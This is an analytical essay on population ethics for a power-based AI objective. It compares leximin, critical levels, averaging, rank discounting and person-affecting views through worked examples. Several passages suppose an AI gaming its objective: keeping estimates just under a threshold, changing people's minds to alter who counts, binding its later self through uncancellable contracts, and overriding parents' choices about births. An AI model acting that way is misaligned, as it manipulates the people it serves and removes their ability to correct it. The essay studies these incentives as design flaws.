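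This solution makes the AI very sensitive to remote possibilities. The being's 0.05 is already about four times the three members' combined contribution. At ξ = 10, the being would outweigh them even if its chance of qualifying were one in a trillion. A designer could exclude beings below some threshold of probability, but the AI would then gain by keeping its estimates just under the threshold.

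The designers must also specify what the AI is uncertain about. If they define the scope as whoever people will eventually recognize, the AI can change who is included by changing people's minds. A definition based on features of the beings themselves avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the features.

### Mice and moral status

In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), the philosopher Peter Vallentyne examined what happens when egalitarians count animals. If wellbeing should be equal and mice are included, an ordinary mouse has a much stronger claim to resources than almost any human, because its wellbeing is much lower. People would have to transfer vast resources to mice. Most people find this absurd, so an egalitarian needs either a reason to leave mice out or a different account of what equality requires.

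The soft minimum leads to the same problem. If a mouse with 1 bit is added to the village of 1,000 people with 10 bits each, then at ξ = 1 it contributes as much to the sum as 512 villagers. Raising the mouse's power to 2 bits would make up for reducing every villager from 1,024 attainable goals to about 815.

An AI would demand such transfers only if they increased the recipient's power. A mouse may be unable to use more options, however much is spent on it. It would then have the same effect on the AI as a dead person counted at 0 bits. An AI using the soft minimum would ignore the mouse, while one using maximin would have no reason to help anybody else. Leximin avoids the maximin problem by moving on to the next weakest being.

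One reply is to give animals' claims less weight. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that the importance of an interest depends partly on the moral status of whoever has it, and that this status comes in degrees, depending on psychological attributes and potentials. A designer could do this in the soft minimum by multiplying the mouse's term by a number below 1. At ξ = 1, a weight of 1/512 would make the mouse count as much as one villager.

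The weight would have to shrink rapidly as ξ rises, to about one part in 10²⁷ at ξ = 10. Under plain maximin, no weight of this kind would help, because the minimum depends only on the weakest being's power. The designer would have to adjust the mouse's power itself, for example by adding 9 bits to put a typical mouse level with a typical villager.

Either adjustment creates a problem for humans with severe cognitive disabilities. The traits that lower a being's status on this view, such as a limited ability to plan, also tend to reduce its power. If the AI applied the adjustment to everyone, some of the people who most need priority could lose it. Comparing each being with what is typical for its species would protect them, but then species membership would matter in its own right, which many defenders of animals reject. Infants pose less of a problem because Kagan also counts potential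 toward status.

### Minds that people can copy

Digital minds, conscious or otherwise morally significant minds that run on computers, could be newly created and newly recognized. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these minds could multiply far faster than people, since making another copy takes only hardware. They could also need less income, and might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

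Familiar egalitarian rules could then fail. If every digital mind could claim a universal basic income, equal payments would soon have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If every digital mind could vote, humans would be a small minority of voters. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding these outcomes would take some combination of privileges for humans and limits on how fast digital minds reproduce. They also cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who sees the likely claims of superior beings as a reason for humans not to create them. His argument resembles the second reason for resisting recognition, except that humans are in the AI's place.

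Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with minds that gain more wellbeing from each unit of resources than humans do. A simple utilitarian would give such minds all resources and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. The soft minimum would not do this as long as it kept counting humans, including any who died. If digital minds had 10 bits of power each and a human fell to 1 bit, that human would count as much as 512 of them.

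However, large numbers of weak minds would be a problem. At ξ = 1, about 16 million copies with 1 bit each would add as much to the sum as 8.3 billion people with 10 bits each. Anyone able to run that many copies could direct much of the AI's effort towards the copies. Under maximin, extra copies have no effect.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. An AI objective could similarly let a group of copies share one place in the sum. This would remove the reward for copying, but a million copies in misery would count no more than one.

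They also compare digital reproduction with a machine that turned garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Human societies would probably restrict its use, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. Some resistance to newcomers may therefore be reasonable. The soft minimum goes further by counting a new mind as a loss even when the mind is powerful and its creator has provided for it.

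People can create digital minds before deciding whether to recognize them, so the AI's incentives depend on when it starts counting them. If it expects to count every new mind from the start, it has a reason to resist their creation. If it counts only minds that people have already recognized, it can help create millions of useful workers without lowering its score. By the time anyone proposed recognizing these workers, the AI would have a large new group to keep out of its scope, and those it already counted would have come to depend on that group's work.

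The case for recognizing some of these minds could be hard to rebut. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An exact emulation of a human brain would meet that condition if it were conscious, but an objective limited to biological humans would exclude it. Shulman and Bostrom also propose that humans and digital minds compromise over resources. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, giving humans 0.01 percent of everything and digital minds the rest could be nearly as good for each side as getting it all. An AI that counted both from the start could help carry out such an agreement, but one that counted only humans would have a reason to treat the digital minds' 99.99 percent as wasted.

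## Ranking populations of different sizes

Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks groups of different sizes only as a side effect of an axiom they adopted for another purpose. Economists have studied such comparisons directly, and several of their rules keep the priority for the worst off but penalize adding a person less heavily. These rules concern welfare, so using them in an AI objective means replacing welfare with power.

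Walter Bossert proposed the simplest extension of maximin in 1990. It compares the worst-off members of two groups and ignores the size of each group, as maximin did in the household and village examples. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, considers this a serious drawback, because one person living alone ranks above any population whose worst-off member has less. For example, a world containing only a hermit with 6 bits of power would rank above a world in which one person has 5 bits and eight billion have 10.

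The case for maximin doesn't require this extension. Zuber derives maximin from four conditions. The first is that people are interchangeable and a gain for everyone is an improvement. The second is that if an option is better for each of two parts of a population, it is better for the whole. The third is that the ranking has no sudden jumps. The fourth, much as in Sakamoto's derivation of leximin, is that small enough losses to any number of others can't outweigh a gain to the worst-off person. Together these conditions require maximin at every group size, but they only compare groups of equal size. A designer could add that the larger group always ranks higher, or always lower, without violating any of them, and leximin also leaves comparisons between groups of different sizes open.

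### What zero power means

Economists who fill this gap usually rely on a fixed point on the welfare scale. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) follows the convention that zero stands for a neutral life, which is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. Zero power has no such meaning, because a person with 0 bits faces one outcome whatever they do but may enjoy it very much, and a person with 10 bits may be miserable.

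The position of zero also depends on the list of goals. Suppose designers split every goal into two versions, so that "on the train" becomes "on the train in a red coat" and "on the train in a blue coat". Anyone who can choose a coat gains 1 bit. If everybody gains that bit, maximin, leximin and the soft minimum still rank groups of the same size in the same order. But a newcomer who had 4.5 bits now has 5.5, which is above a critical level of 5. A designer who sets a critical level in bits would have to reconsider it whenever the list changes.

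### Filling up the smaller group

*Critical-level leximin* compares two groups of different sizes by adding imaginary people at a chosen critical level c to the smaller group until the groups are equally large, and then applying ordinary leximin. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) helped to establish it in *Leximin population ethics*, and Kamaga (2017) defines it formally in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*.

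Suppose c is 5 bits and a newcomer may join three people with 7, 8 and 10 bits.

| Newcomer's power | Without the newcomer, filled up | With the newcomer | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 4, 7, 8, 10 | without |
| 5 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | equally good |
| 6 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | with |

Bossert's maximin would reject all three newcomers, because each has less than the present minimum of 7 bits. Critical-level leximin accepts the one with 6 bits, who would be the weakest person in the group. It also gives the same results if one of the three existing members has only 1 bit, whereas adding any of the newcomers would then make no difference under maximin.

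Blackorby and colleagues derive the rule mainly from two axioms. *Hammond Equity* favours a change in which a worse-off person gains and a better-off person loses, as long as the gap between them narrows without reversing. *Independence of the Utilities of the Dead* requires that the welfare of people who have already died should not affect the ranking. Kamaga extends the rule to an endless sequence of generations and derives it from five conditions:

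- A gain for someone improves the outcome if nobody loses.
- Swapping the positions of two generations makes no difference.
- In at least one case, there is a level at which adding a person leaves the outcome equally good.
- Adding the same people to both options never changes their order.
- Hammond Equity holds in at least one generation.

The third condition requires a critical level in only one case, but together with the fourth, it implies the same level in every other case. Suppose that a village ranks equally with and without an extra person who has 5 bits. By the fourth condition, the tie remains if we add a second village's inhabitants to both options and then remove the first village's. Adding a person with 5 bits to the second village alone must therefore make no difference either. The soft minimum also satisfies the fourth condition, but it fails the third because it has no finite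 critical level in any case.

An AI with this rule would resist a birth if the objective assigns the infant less power than c, and favour it if the objective assigns more. With c at 5 bits, it would resist the birth of a child with 0 or 3.9 bits of power and favour the birth of a child with 7 or 9.4 bits, the values that came from different discount factors. A designer could remove the resistance by setting c below the power of any infant.

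### Just below and just above the critical level

Leximin makes the exact value of the critical level c extremely important. Tarsney and Thomas point out that adding one person slightly below c makes the outcome worse, no matter how many people above c are added at the same time. With c at 5 bits, an AI would refuse to add a million people with 20 bits each if it had to add one person with 4.9 bits as well.

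The same priority would allow an AI to take much of parents' power. Suppose two parents have 10 bits each and could have a child with 4. The filled-up list is 5, 10, 10 without the child and 4, 10, 10 with the child. The AI would rather prevent the birth even if this cut each parent from 1,024 attainable goals to 17, because 17 goals is still slightly more than 4 bits.

If the child would have 6 bits, the AI would instead accept the birth even if it cut each parent from 1,024 attainable goals to 33, since everyone would then have more than 5 bits, while the childless list includes an imaginary person with exactly 5. Zuber objects more generally that, under critical-level leximin, any population with excellent lives is worse than one with a single additional person in which everyone is barely above the critical level.

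Changing c only replaces one problem with the other. If c is 0 and power is never negative, no newcomer makes the outcome worse, but the AI would reduce both parents to two attainable goals each to add a child who also has two. This resembles the *repugnant conclusion*, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Kamaga's infinite-horizon rules avoid it if c is above 0, but they can then count adding a person with a life worth living as a loss, even when it affects nobody else.

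A less extreme option is to add a constant to each person's term, which gives the soft minimum a finite critical level. At ξ = 1 and c = 5, one newcomer with 10 bits makes up for 13 newcomers with 4.9, so the objection about a single person just below the critical level no longer applies. The AI would still accept some loss to the parents for the birth of a child with 6 bits, but it would let them fall only to about 114 attainable goals each, instead of 33. A newborn with 0 bits remains a large loss that no gain to the two parents could make up for.

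### Critical levels that vary

One fixed critical level for all populations may seem arbitrary, since 5 bits could be a lot in a poor society and very little in a rich one. Blackorby and colleagues also study *positional-extension leximin*, which lets the critical level differ between populations. For this rule, they replace the requirement about the dead with an axiom they call Positional Leximin Consistency. They compare the two rules in the pure population problem (how many people should share a fixed stock of resources) and conclude that critical-level leximin is ethically more attractive.

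The level of power a newcomer needs to improve the outcome can depend on who is already present. For example, a rule might list each population's power from lowest to highest and prefer the list with the higher value at the first position where they differ, or the longer list if they agree until the shorter one ends. If two people have 3 and 5 bits, adding a third with 4 bits makes the outcome worse, because the second-lowest value falls from 5 to 4. Adding a third with 5 bits makes it better. Under this rule, a newcomer would have to at least match the strongest person present, which few infants could do.

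A varying level can also make the ranking inconsistent. In *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level*, Arlegi, Ballester and colleagues (2000) studied rules that fill up the smaller group with people at a level that depends on that group. They proved that if the level is strictly monotonic, the ranking is intransitive, so A can rank above B and B above C without A ranking above C. Their remedy was a weaker monotonicity condition. Arlegi and Nieto (2012) published the same result and remedy in *Egalitarianism, Variable Population and Monotonic Critical Level*.

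The following example (not theirs) shows how a cycle can arise when the smaller group's average power is its critical level.

| Comparison | Lists after filling up | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A (0, 9, 9) and B (0, 8, 16) | no filling needed | A, because 9 is more than 8 |
| B and C (0, 7, 9, 9) | B becomes 0, 8, 8, 16 | B, because 8 is more than 7 |
| C and A | A becomes 0, 6, 9, 9 | C, because 7 is more than 6 |

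A ranks above B because the 16 bits of B's strongest member don't affect the leximin comparison. But those 16 bits raise B's average, which raises the level of the imaginary fourth person. Group C is group A plus a newcomer with 7 bits. An AI that started from A would admit the newcomer, then prefer to move to B, and then prefer to return to A. None of the three outcomes is best, so the rule doesn't determine whether the AI should admit the newcomer.

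### Averaging the soft minimum

The soft minimum's penalty on larger populations disappears if the designer averages the terms before taking the logarithm:

averaged P = −log₂(average of 2^(−ξI) over all persons counted)

Dividing the averaged P by ξ gives the *equal-power level*, the power that would produce the same score if everyone had it. A newcomer raises the score if their power is above that level and lowers it if their power is below. The next table compares the two versions at ξ = 1, when everyone already present has 10 bits.

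| Situation | Fall in P with the sum (bits) | Fall in P with the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents, newborn with 0 bits | 9.00 | 8.42 |
| Two parents, newborn with 9.4 bits | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Village of 1,000, newborn with 0 bits | 1.017 | 1.016 |
| Village of 1,000, newborn with 9.4 bits | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| Village of 1,000, adult with 10 bits | 0.0014 | 0 |

Averaging helps when a newcomer is as powerful as everyone else, but it hardly helps when the newcomer is a powerless infant. The equal-power level is never below the least power anyone has, so a newcomer who is the weakest person always lowers the score unless everyone has the same power.

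The equal-power level also depends on people whom the birth doesn't affect. If the world population consists of 8.3 billion people with 10 bits each and a year's newborns with 0, the level is about 5.9 bits at ξ = 1 and 0.6 bits at ξ = 10. Adding a child with 3.9 bits would therefore lower the score at ξ = 1 and raise it at ξ = 10. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, object to averages of welfare for a similar reason. Adding a person slightly above the average counts as an improvement however low the average is, and adding one slightly below it counts as a loss however high the average is. They find the first result especially hard to accept. An AI with an averaged score would most readily accept new people with little power where the existing people are already badly off.

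Averaging can stop a large number of newcomers from outweighing a benefit to existing people. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a choice between raising ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 and creating new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating new people gives the higher total if there are enough of them, but raising the existing people gives the higher average however many newcomers there could be. This protection can disappear when the objective also counts a very large population that the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that averages of this type then behave like a sum with a fixed critical level. For the averaged soft minimum, their theorem gives exactly the sum with a finite c described above, where c is the equal-power level of the unaffected people.

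Heitzig and Potham's axiom P4 doesn't allow averaging. Under P4, adding an all-powerful person should leave the score unchanged. With averaging, that person adds nothing to the sum but increases the number it is divided by, so the average falls and the score rises. In a household of two, the score rises by 0.58 bits. The axioms for a group of fixed size allow averaging, because there it only adds the same constant to every option's score. A designer who wanted the averaged version would have to replace P4 and find another way to connect the formulas for groups of different sizes.

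### Discounting by rank

Instead of transforming each person's level, a *rank-discounted* rule orders people from the worst off to the best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. In the version by Asheim and Zuber, as Tarsney and Thomas simplify it, the value of a population is

β × (lowest level) + β² × (second lowest) + β³ × (third lowest) + …

with β between 0 and 1. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, name the general form of this rule as one of two important candidates for evaluating policies that change the population. The other is a sum with a critical level. They also show that one of Asheim and Zuber's new axioms, combined with some uncontroversial conditions, is enough to rule out the repugnant conclusion.

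A weak newcomer takes the first place in the order and pushes everyone else back by one, which multiplies their combined value by β. For two parents with 10 bits each and β = 0.5, the value before a birth is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. After the birth of a child with I bits, it is 0.5 × I + 3.75, so the value falls unless the child has at least 7.5 bits. If N people all have 10 bits, the newcomer needs at least 10 × (1 − β^N) bits.

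| People already present | Power needed at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.9 | At β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 20 | just under 10 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | just under 10 | just under 10 | just under 10 |

At β = 0.99, a household robot would favor adding a child with 3.9 bits, while a village robot with the same rule would oppose adding a child with 9.4. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough unaffected population, the rule turns into critical-level leximin, with the critical level c equal to the highest welfare level in that population. If enough people have a welfare of 100, adding two people at 99 becomes better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Adding a third person at 99.9 makes the outcome worse. They call this type of result the *Snobbish Conclusion* and find it crazy, because adding excellent lives can count as a loss merely because enough slightly better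 ones exist.

Sakamoto criticizes rank discounting for a different reason, arguing that it protects minorities too much and neglects society as a whole. At β = 0.99, the combined weight of everyone else is at most 99 times that of the weakest person, however many people there are. A loss of 1 bit for the weakest person would therefore outweigh a gain of a hundredth of a bit for each other person. People who want a large ξ may see this as an advantage.

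Tarsney and Thomas also consider weights that stop falling at some level above zero. With these weights, a newcomer hardly changes anyone else's weight when the unaffected population is large. The rule then approaches a simple total, as long as the newcomers are no worse off than the worst-off person already there. If an AI used this version and already counted many people, some of them at 0 bits, it would treat nearly every birth as a gain. But it would also value a bit of power almost equally whoever received it, so it would give the weakest almost no priority.

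### Giving weight to numbers

Zuber proposes *population-adjusted maximin*, which multiplies the lowest welfare level by a weight that depends on population size if that level is positive, and leaves it unchanged if it is zero or negative. The weight is 1 for a single person and never falls as the population grows. Zuber derives the rule by adding two conditions to maximin. Every population must have a critical level, though the level may vary, and multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number must not change the ranking.

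If the weight equals the number of people, two parents with 10 bits each score 2 × 10 = 20. A child with 7 bits raises the score to 3 × 7 = 21, so the AI favours the birth, but a child with 3.9 bits lowers it to 11.7. In the village, the score before a birth is 10,000, and even a child with 9.4 bits lowers it to about 9,409, because one extra person raises the weight by only a thousandth. A child with 0 bits brings the score to zero in any group. Once somebody has 0 bits, further newcomers make no difference unless their power is negative, and the AI has no reason to help anyone until it can help everyone who has 0 bits.

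Zuber shows that the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion only if the weight has an upper bound. Applying the rule to power causes another problem, because multiplication requires a meaningful zero. Two people with 10 bits each score 20, which is more than the 19.5 scored by three people with 6.5 bits each. If a longer list of goals gives everyone 1 more bit, the scores become 22 and 22.5, and the group of three ranks higher.

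Zuber also asks how many people a planner with such a rule would want. In his model, the present generation shares a natural resource with a next generation whose size the planner chooses. Whatever the present generation leaves unused grows before the next one uses it. An egalitarian planner gives everyone the same consumption. If the unused resource doubles and the next generation is as large as the present one, each person consumes two-thirds of what each member of the present generation could consume if there were no next generation. When the rule gives no weight to population size, the best size for the next generation is therefore always zero. A planner who maximizes average welfare may choose to have a next generation if productivity grows fast enough.

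In this model, nobody starts life helpless, and the planner opposes births only because more people have to share the resource. An AI that divides a limited amount of help among the people it counts could oppose them for the same reason. Giving weight to the number of people can reverse the result. Zuber proves that increasing this weight never reduces the best population size. In a numerical example with plentiful resources, the egalitarian planner chooses a slightly larger population than the utilitarian one.

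### A newcomer at zero

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a better formula could solve everything. A rule leads to the *sadistic conclusion* if it can prefer adding people with bad lives to adding people with good ones. Ranking populations by average welfare does this. In Sakamoto's example, ten people have a welfare of 10. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

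Sakamoto proves that no ranking can avoid both conclusions and also meet four conditions. The ranking must have no sudden jumps, must not prefer an unequal distribution to an equal one with the same total, and must favour a gain that everyone shares equally. It must also allow large enough gains to the existing people to make up for adding one person at zero.

The proof starts with people whose welfare is very close to zero. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, adding one person slightly above zero must be at least as good as adding many slightly below it, and adding many slightly above must be at least as good as adding one slightly below. If the ranking doesn't jump as welfare changes slightly, adding one person at exactly zero must then be as good as adding a thousand. So if gains to the existing people make up for adding one person at zero, they must also make up for adding a thousand or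 a million. Sharing the total welfare equally among all these people doesn't make the outcome worse, but leaves everyone barely above zero. A huge population with tiny welfare is then at least as good as the original one, which is the repugnant conclusion.

Once Sakamoto drops the fourth condition, a rule can satisfy the others. This rule is the sum of a geometric mean and a term with an upper limit. The geometric mean falls to zero as soon as one person is at zero, so a single such newcomer can greatly lower the value of a flourishing population, and gains to the others may never be enough to make up for it. A second newcomer at zero has no effect. An AI with this rule would resist the first powerless infant and ignore the rest, much as an AI using maximin would.

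The theorem doesn't apply directly to power because its first step requires levels below zero, which the 2026 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't have. It would apply if a designer treated some positive amount of power as the level of a neutral life and measured everyone from there. But the infants who caused the difficulty would then be below the neutral level, and avoiding the sadistic conclusion would give the AI a reason to prefer other newcomers to these infants.

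### Leaving some pairs unranked

An objective could also leave open whether some births make the outcome better or worse. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert and colleagues argue that a complete ranking is less convincing when some people exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Their rules add up how far each person is above or below a critical level. One outcome counts as at least as good as another only if its total is higher by at least a threshold, which depends on the difference in population size. The threshold is zero when the populations are the same size, so the rules always rank such outcomes.

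Suppose the critical level is 5 bits and the threshold is 3 bits for each additional person. The AI counts a newcomer with 8 bits or more as an improvement and one with 2 bits or less as a loss. It leaves anyone in between unranked, such as a child with 3.9 or 7 bits. A newborn with 0 bits falls below that range, so the AI still resists the birth.

If the threshold is 3 bits regardless of how many people are added, the result depends on how many births the AI considers together. One child with 4 bits falls 1 bit short of the critical level, so the birth remains unranked. Three such children fall short by 3 bits in total and count as a loss. An AI with this rule would not rank a single couple's options, but would oppose a housing policy that led to thousands of similar births.

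For groups of equal size, these rules maximize total welfare and give no priority to the worst off. A designer could restore that priority by using the soft minimum with a finite critical level, calculating the score at each end of a band of critical levels, and letting the AI act only when both scores agree. This would require changing Heitzig and Potham's robot, which chooses between actions by the difference in a single score. The designer would also have to specify what the robot does when the scores disagree. If it leaves the decision to the people concerned, its objective gives it no reason to interfere with births inside the band.

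The band has to reach down to 0 bits to cover powerless infants, and how they are ranked then depends on the exact definition. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert and colleagues distinguish two theories that earlier writers often treated as equivalent. *Critical-band* utilitarianism ranks one outcome at least as good as another if it is at least as good for every critical level in the band. *Critical-range* utilitarianism ranks it better only if it is strictly better for every level. If the band runs from 0 to 10 bits inclusive, the first theory counts the birth of an infant with exactly 0 bits as a loss, while the second leaves it unranked.

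A band this wide also leaves much of what happens to existing people unranked. With a critical level of 5 (a threshold of 5 bits for each additional person), a child who would have 6 bits adds 1 bit to the total. The AI would therefore not rank the birth as a loss even if one parent lost almost 6 bits as a result and was left with about 17 attainable goals instead of 1,024. If nobody were born, the same rule would count losing a single bit as a worse outcome.

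## Judging only by the people already counted

The rules economists use to compare populations all put some value on a newcomer, and for a powerless infant that value is usually negative. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that adding people has no value of its own. In 1973 he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", which Broome (2005) quotes in *Should We Value Population?*. An AI would be neutral in the same way if it used a *population-relative evaluation*, which judges options only by their effect on a specified group and ignores whether anyone else comes into existence.

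Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, reports two arguments by Narveson. The first is that an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody, and existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare. The second is that we can't owe a person a duty to create them, because if we didn't create them, there would be nobody we had failed.

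Neutrality is widespread in practice. When economists estimate the value of road safety, they count the lives it saves but almost never the children and grandchildren the survivors later have. Broome argues that fear of crowding doesn't explain this. If new people harmed the rest of us by more than their lives are worth, he says, the same would have to be true on average of people already here, yet we work hard to keep those people alive.

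### Whose power settles the question

A designer could pick the group in at least three ways:

- *Present people* are those alive when the AI chooses.
- *Common people* are those who exist at some time in every option the AI is considering.
- Under *own-standard* evaluation, each possible population ranks the outcomes in which it exists, and nothing ranks one population's outcomes against another's.

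Counting only present or common people removes the direct penalty for a birth. In the village of 1,000 people with 10 bits each, a newborn with 0 bits lowered P by 1.02 bits, but P for the 1,000 adults alone is 0.034 with or without the newborn. The result no longer depends on how steeply the measure discounts an infant's later goals, or on what number a designer assigns to someone never born. Own-standard evaluation also has no penalty, because it doesn't compare the village with and without the child. For the same reason, it can't guide an AI that must decide whether to help a couple conceive.

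Whichever group the AI uses, it has to count the same people in every option it compares, including any who die. Broome calls everyone who lives at some point in history the *timeless population*, and notes that killing a person does not remove them from it.

The choice of whom to count also matters for immigrants. An outsider at a border exists whether or not they are admitted, so an AI that counts the people who exist in every option already counts them. If "present people" means only a country's present members, the AI can still resist a newcomer who would make those members worse off.

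### A resource and a later child

Suppose two people are alive now and will have a child in the next period. If they use up a resource, such as a forest, they will have 10 and 9 bits of power and the child will have 2. If they conserve it, they will have 10 and 8 bits and the child will have 8.

| Whose power the AI counts | Measure | Use up | Conserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two present people | Minimum | 9 | 8 | use up |
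| The two present people | P at ξ = 1 | 8.42 | 7.68 | use up |
| All three | Minimum | 2 | 8 | conserve |
| All three | P at ξ = 1 | 1.98 | 6.83 | conserve |

An AI that counts only present people takes 6 bits of power from the child to give one of those people 1 bit, because its objective doesn't include the child's power. Once it counts the child too, the AI ranks the same two options in the opposite order.

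An AI that counts common people does better here, because the child exists in both options. Now suppose the two people could also have no child and use up the resource, which leaves them with 10 and 9 bits. The child no longer exists in every option, so the AI stops counting it. Using up the resource and having the child then ties for first place with the new option. The AI may well leave the child with 2 bits just because the new option is available, even if nobody takes it.

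Comparing the options in pairs, counting only the people who exist in both, leads to a contradiction. Conserving is better than using up, because the child exists in both and gains 6 bits. Using up is as good as having no child, because the two adults fare the same in both. But having no child is better than conserving, because one adult has 9 bits instead of 8. Broome calls this kind of rule the *constituency condition* and rejects it because it violates transitivity in this way.

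### Whether the AI would bind its later self

An AI that counts only present people will start counting the child at birth, which makes no difference to the forest if it is already gone. But suppose a company would fell the forest over thirty years. The AI can foresee that it would stop the felling once it counts the child. By its present standard, stopping would be a loss of 0.74 bits, so it has a reason to keep its later self from doing so, for instance by signing a contract that nobody can cancel or by getting the present list of people written permanently into its objective.

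If the AI's choices are as soft as the gridworld robot's (β = 5) and the differences last, the odds are about 13 to 1 that it binds itself when it can do so without any loss. The odds are about 20 million to 1 that the later AI would cancel the contract if it could. The AI would accept binding even if it took almost one bit from the person with 9 bits, or nearly half of their 512 attainable goals, because they would still have more than the 8 bits they would have if the forest were conserved.

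Heitzig and Potham want their robot to make commitments. They prove that, with a single rational person, a robot that always maximizes loses nothing by committing to whatever it would have done anyway. But when more people will arrive later, commitments let the people present today lock in an advantage over them.

The economist Partha Dasgupta asked whether parents would be entitled to make such a binding choice before their child exists. He left the question open, but Broome thinks the most plausible answer is no. The parents belong to the group both before and after the birth, and it would be strange if they had to work for one outcome until conception and for the opposite outcome afterward. In his later article, Broome makes a similar complaint about any theory on which value depends on when one judges. Under such a theory, an agent could act as it should while knowing that it will later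 have good reason to undo the act.

An AI that can't bind itself expects that any child will lead to conservation. The present people would then have 10 and 8 bits, compared with 10 and 9 without a child, so the AI prefers that there be no child, again by 0.74 bits. It opposes the birth because it expects to treat the child fairly, whereas an AI that can bind itself would allow the birth and leave the child badly off.

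Dasgupta's own theory, as Broome describes it, reaches the second of these results by design. Each population has its own standard of better and worse, which gives full weight to its members' wellbeing and a smaller weight, t, to that of outsiders. For each population that might exist, the present population first finds the option that is best by that population's standard. It then chooses among these options by its own present standard.

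If bits replace wellbeing, conserving is the best option with a child, because its total is 26 rather than 21. Conserving is worth 18 + 8t to the present people and having no child is worth 19, so they choose to have the child only if t is more than one eighth. The first stage stops them from exploiting a child, but if they give outsiders a low weight, they won't have one when treating it fairly reduces their own power at all. Raising t doesn't help if the AI uses the soft minimum, because the child's term makes the score worse at any positive weight.

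Broome doubts that the theory has a sound basis. Dasgupta compares a possible child to somebody outside the family, whose claims are weaker than a member's. This comparison suits immigration better than birth, because an outsider who wants to join a community would be better off inside it, but a child who might never exist has no interest in being created, so there is nothing to outweigh.

A designer could avoid the conflict between earlier and later selves by rewarding the AI for each step separately, according to the change in P for whoever was there when the step began. The AI would then maximize the same total throughout. A birth would not lower its reward, and a death would count as a loss if the dead stay in that step's comparison at 0 bits. But the AI would be rewarded as each child grew up and gained power. In a household with two parents at 10 bits each, a child who goes from 0 bits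 to 10 adds about 8.4 bits to the total. The AI would therefore push for births, and it would gain most from children who start at 0 bits.

### When a child uses what others need

An AI that ignores the child's power still counts the child's effects on everyone else's power. If raising a child takes 1 bit from each parent, P for two parents with 10 bits each falls from 9 to 8. That is far less than the 9-bit fall when the AI also counted the infant at 0, but at β = 5 the odds are still 32 to 1 against the birth if the AI can prevent it without reducing the parents' power.

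Removing the parents' choice about having a child would reduce their power. If, as assumed earlier, the choice is worth 1 bit to each parent for as long as the child's effects last, an AI that counts only the parents leaves the choice open whenever a child would reduce each parent's power by less than 1 bit. This is much better than the result for a newborn at 0 bits, where the AI left the choice open only if a birth was very unlikely.

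An AI that serves present people treats a child as a means to their power, so the child's effect on neighbours matters too. Suppose the parents live in the village of 1,000, and a child, who is certain to be born if they have the choice, would not reduce the parents' power but would take up places at the school and the clinic. At ξ = 1, the AI would take away the parents' choice if the child made each of the other 998 villagers lose more than about two of their 1,024 attainable goals. If they each gained that many instead, say because the child became the village's doctor, the AI would favour the birth.

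The AI's attention can be one of the scarce resources. A household robot that predicts it will spend its nights with the baby also predicts that the parents will get less of its help.

### Efficiency with and without the unborn

Economists usually call an outcome efficient if no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. That test doesn't work when the alternatives contain different people. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) extends it in two ways. *P-efficiency* applies the test to everyone who might ever be born, which requires assigning a level of wellbeing to people who never exist. *A-efficiency* applies the test only to people who are alive in both outcomes.

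A working-paper version, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2004), illustrates the difference with one unit of food, which one person could eat alone or two people could share. Eating alone is efficient on either definition. Sharing is not A-efficient, because the first person would be better off alone and the second, who would then not exist, isn't counted. If never existing counts as worse than having half a unit, sharing is P-efficient, because the second person would be worse off if the first ate alone.

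The next table applies both tests to the resource case. For P-efficiency, an unborn child counts as having 0 bits. The classifications are calculated from the definitions.

| Outcome | Power (bits) | A-efficient | P-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use up, child | 10, 9, 2 | yes | yes |
| Conserve, child | 10, 8, 8 | no | yes |
| Use up, no child | 10, 9 | yes | no |

A-efficiency rules out the only outcome in which the child does well, because one adult would gain a bit if there were no child. P-efficiency rules out having no child, because having a child with 2 bits leaves nobody worse off. An AI that first discarded the outcomes that fail one of these tests, then applied maximin to whoever exists in each remaining outcome, would conserve the resource for the child under P-efficiency and prevent the birth under A-efficiency.

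The P-efficient result depends on the level assigned to the unborn. If that level were 3 bits instead of 0, having no child would pass the test, and having a child and using up the resource would fail. More generally, Golosov and colleagues prove that an outcome with fewer people can never be P-better if each person who drops out was better off than the unborn and the unborn don't care how others fare. An AI that acted only on P-improvements would therefore never prevent such a birth. However, the test allows very unequal distributions. In one of their examples, two siblings are born and one consumes everything, yet the outcome is still P-efficient.

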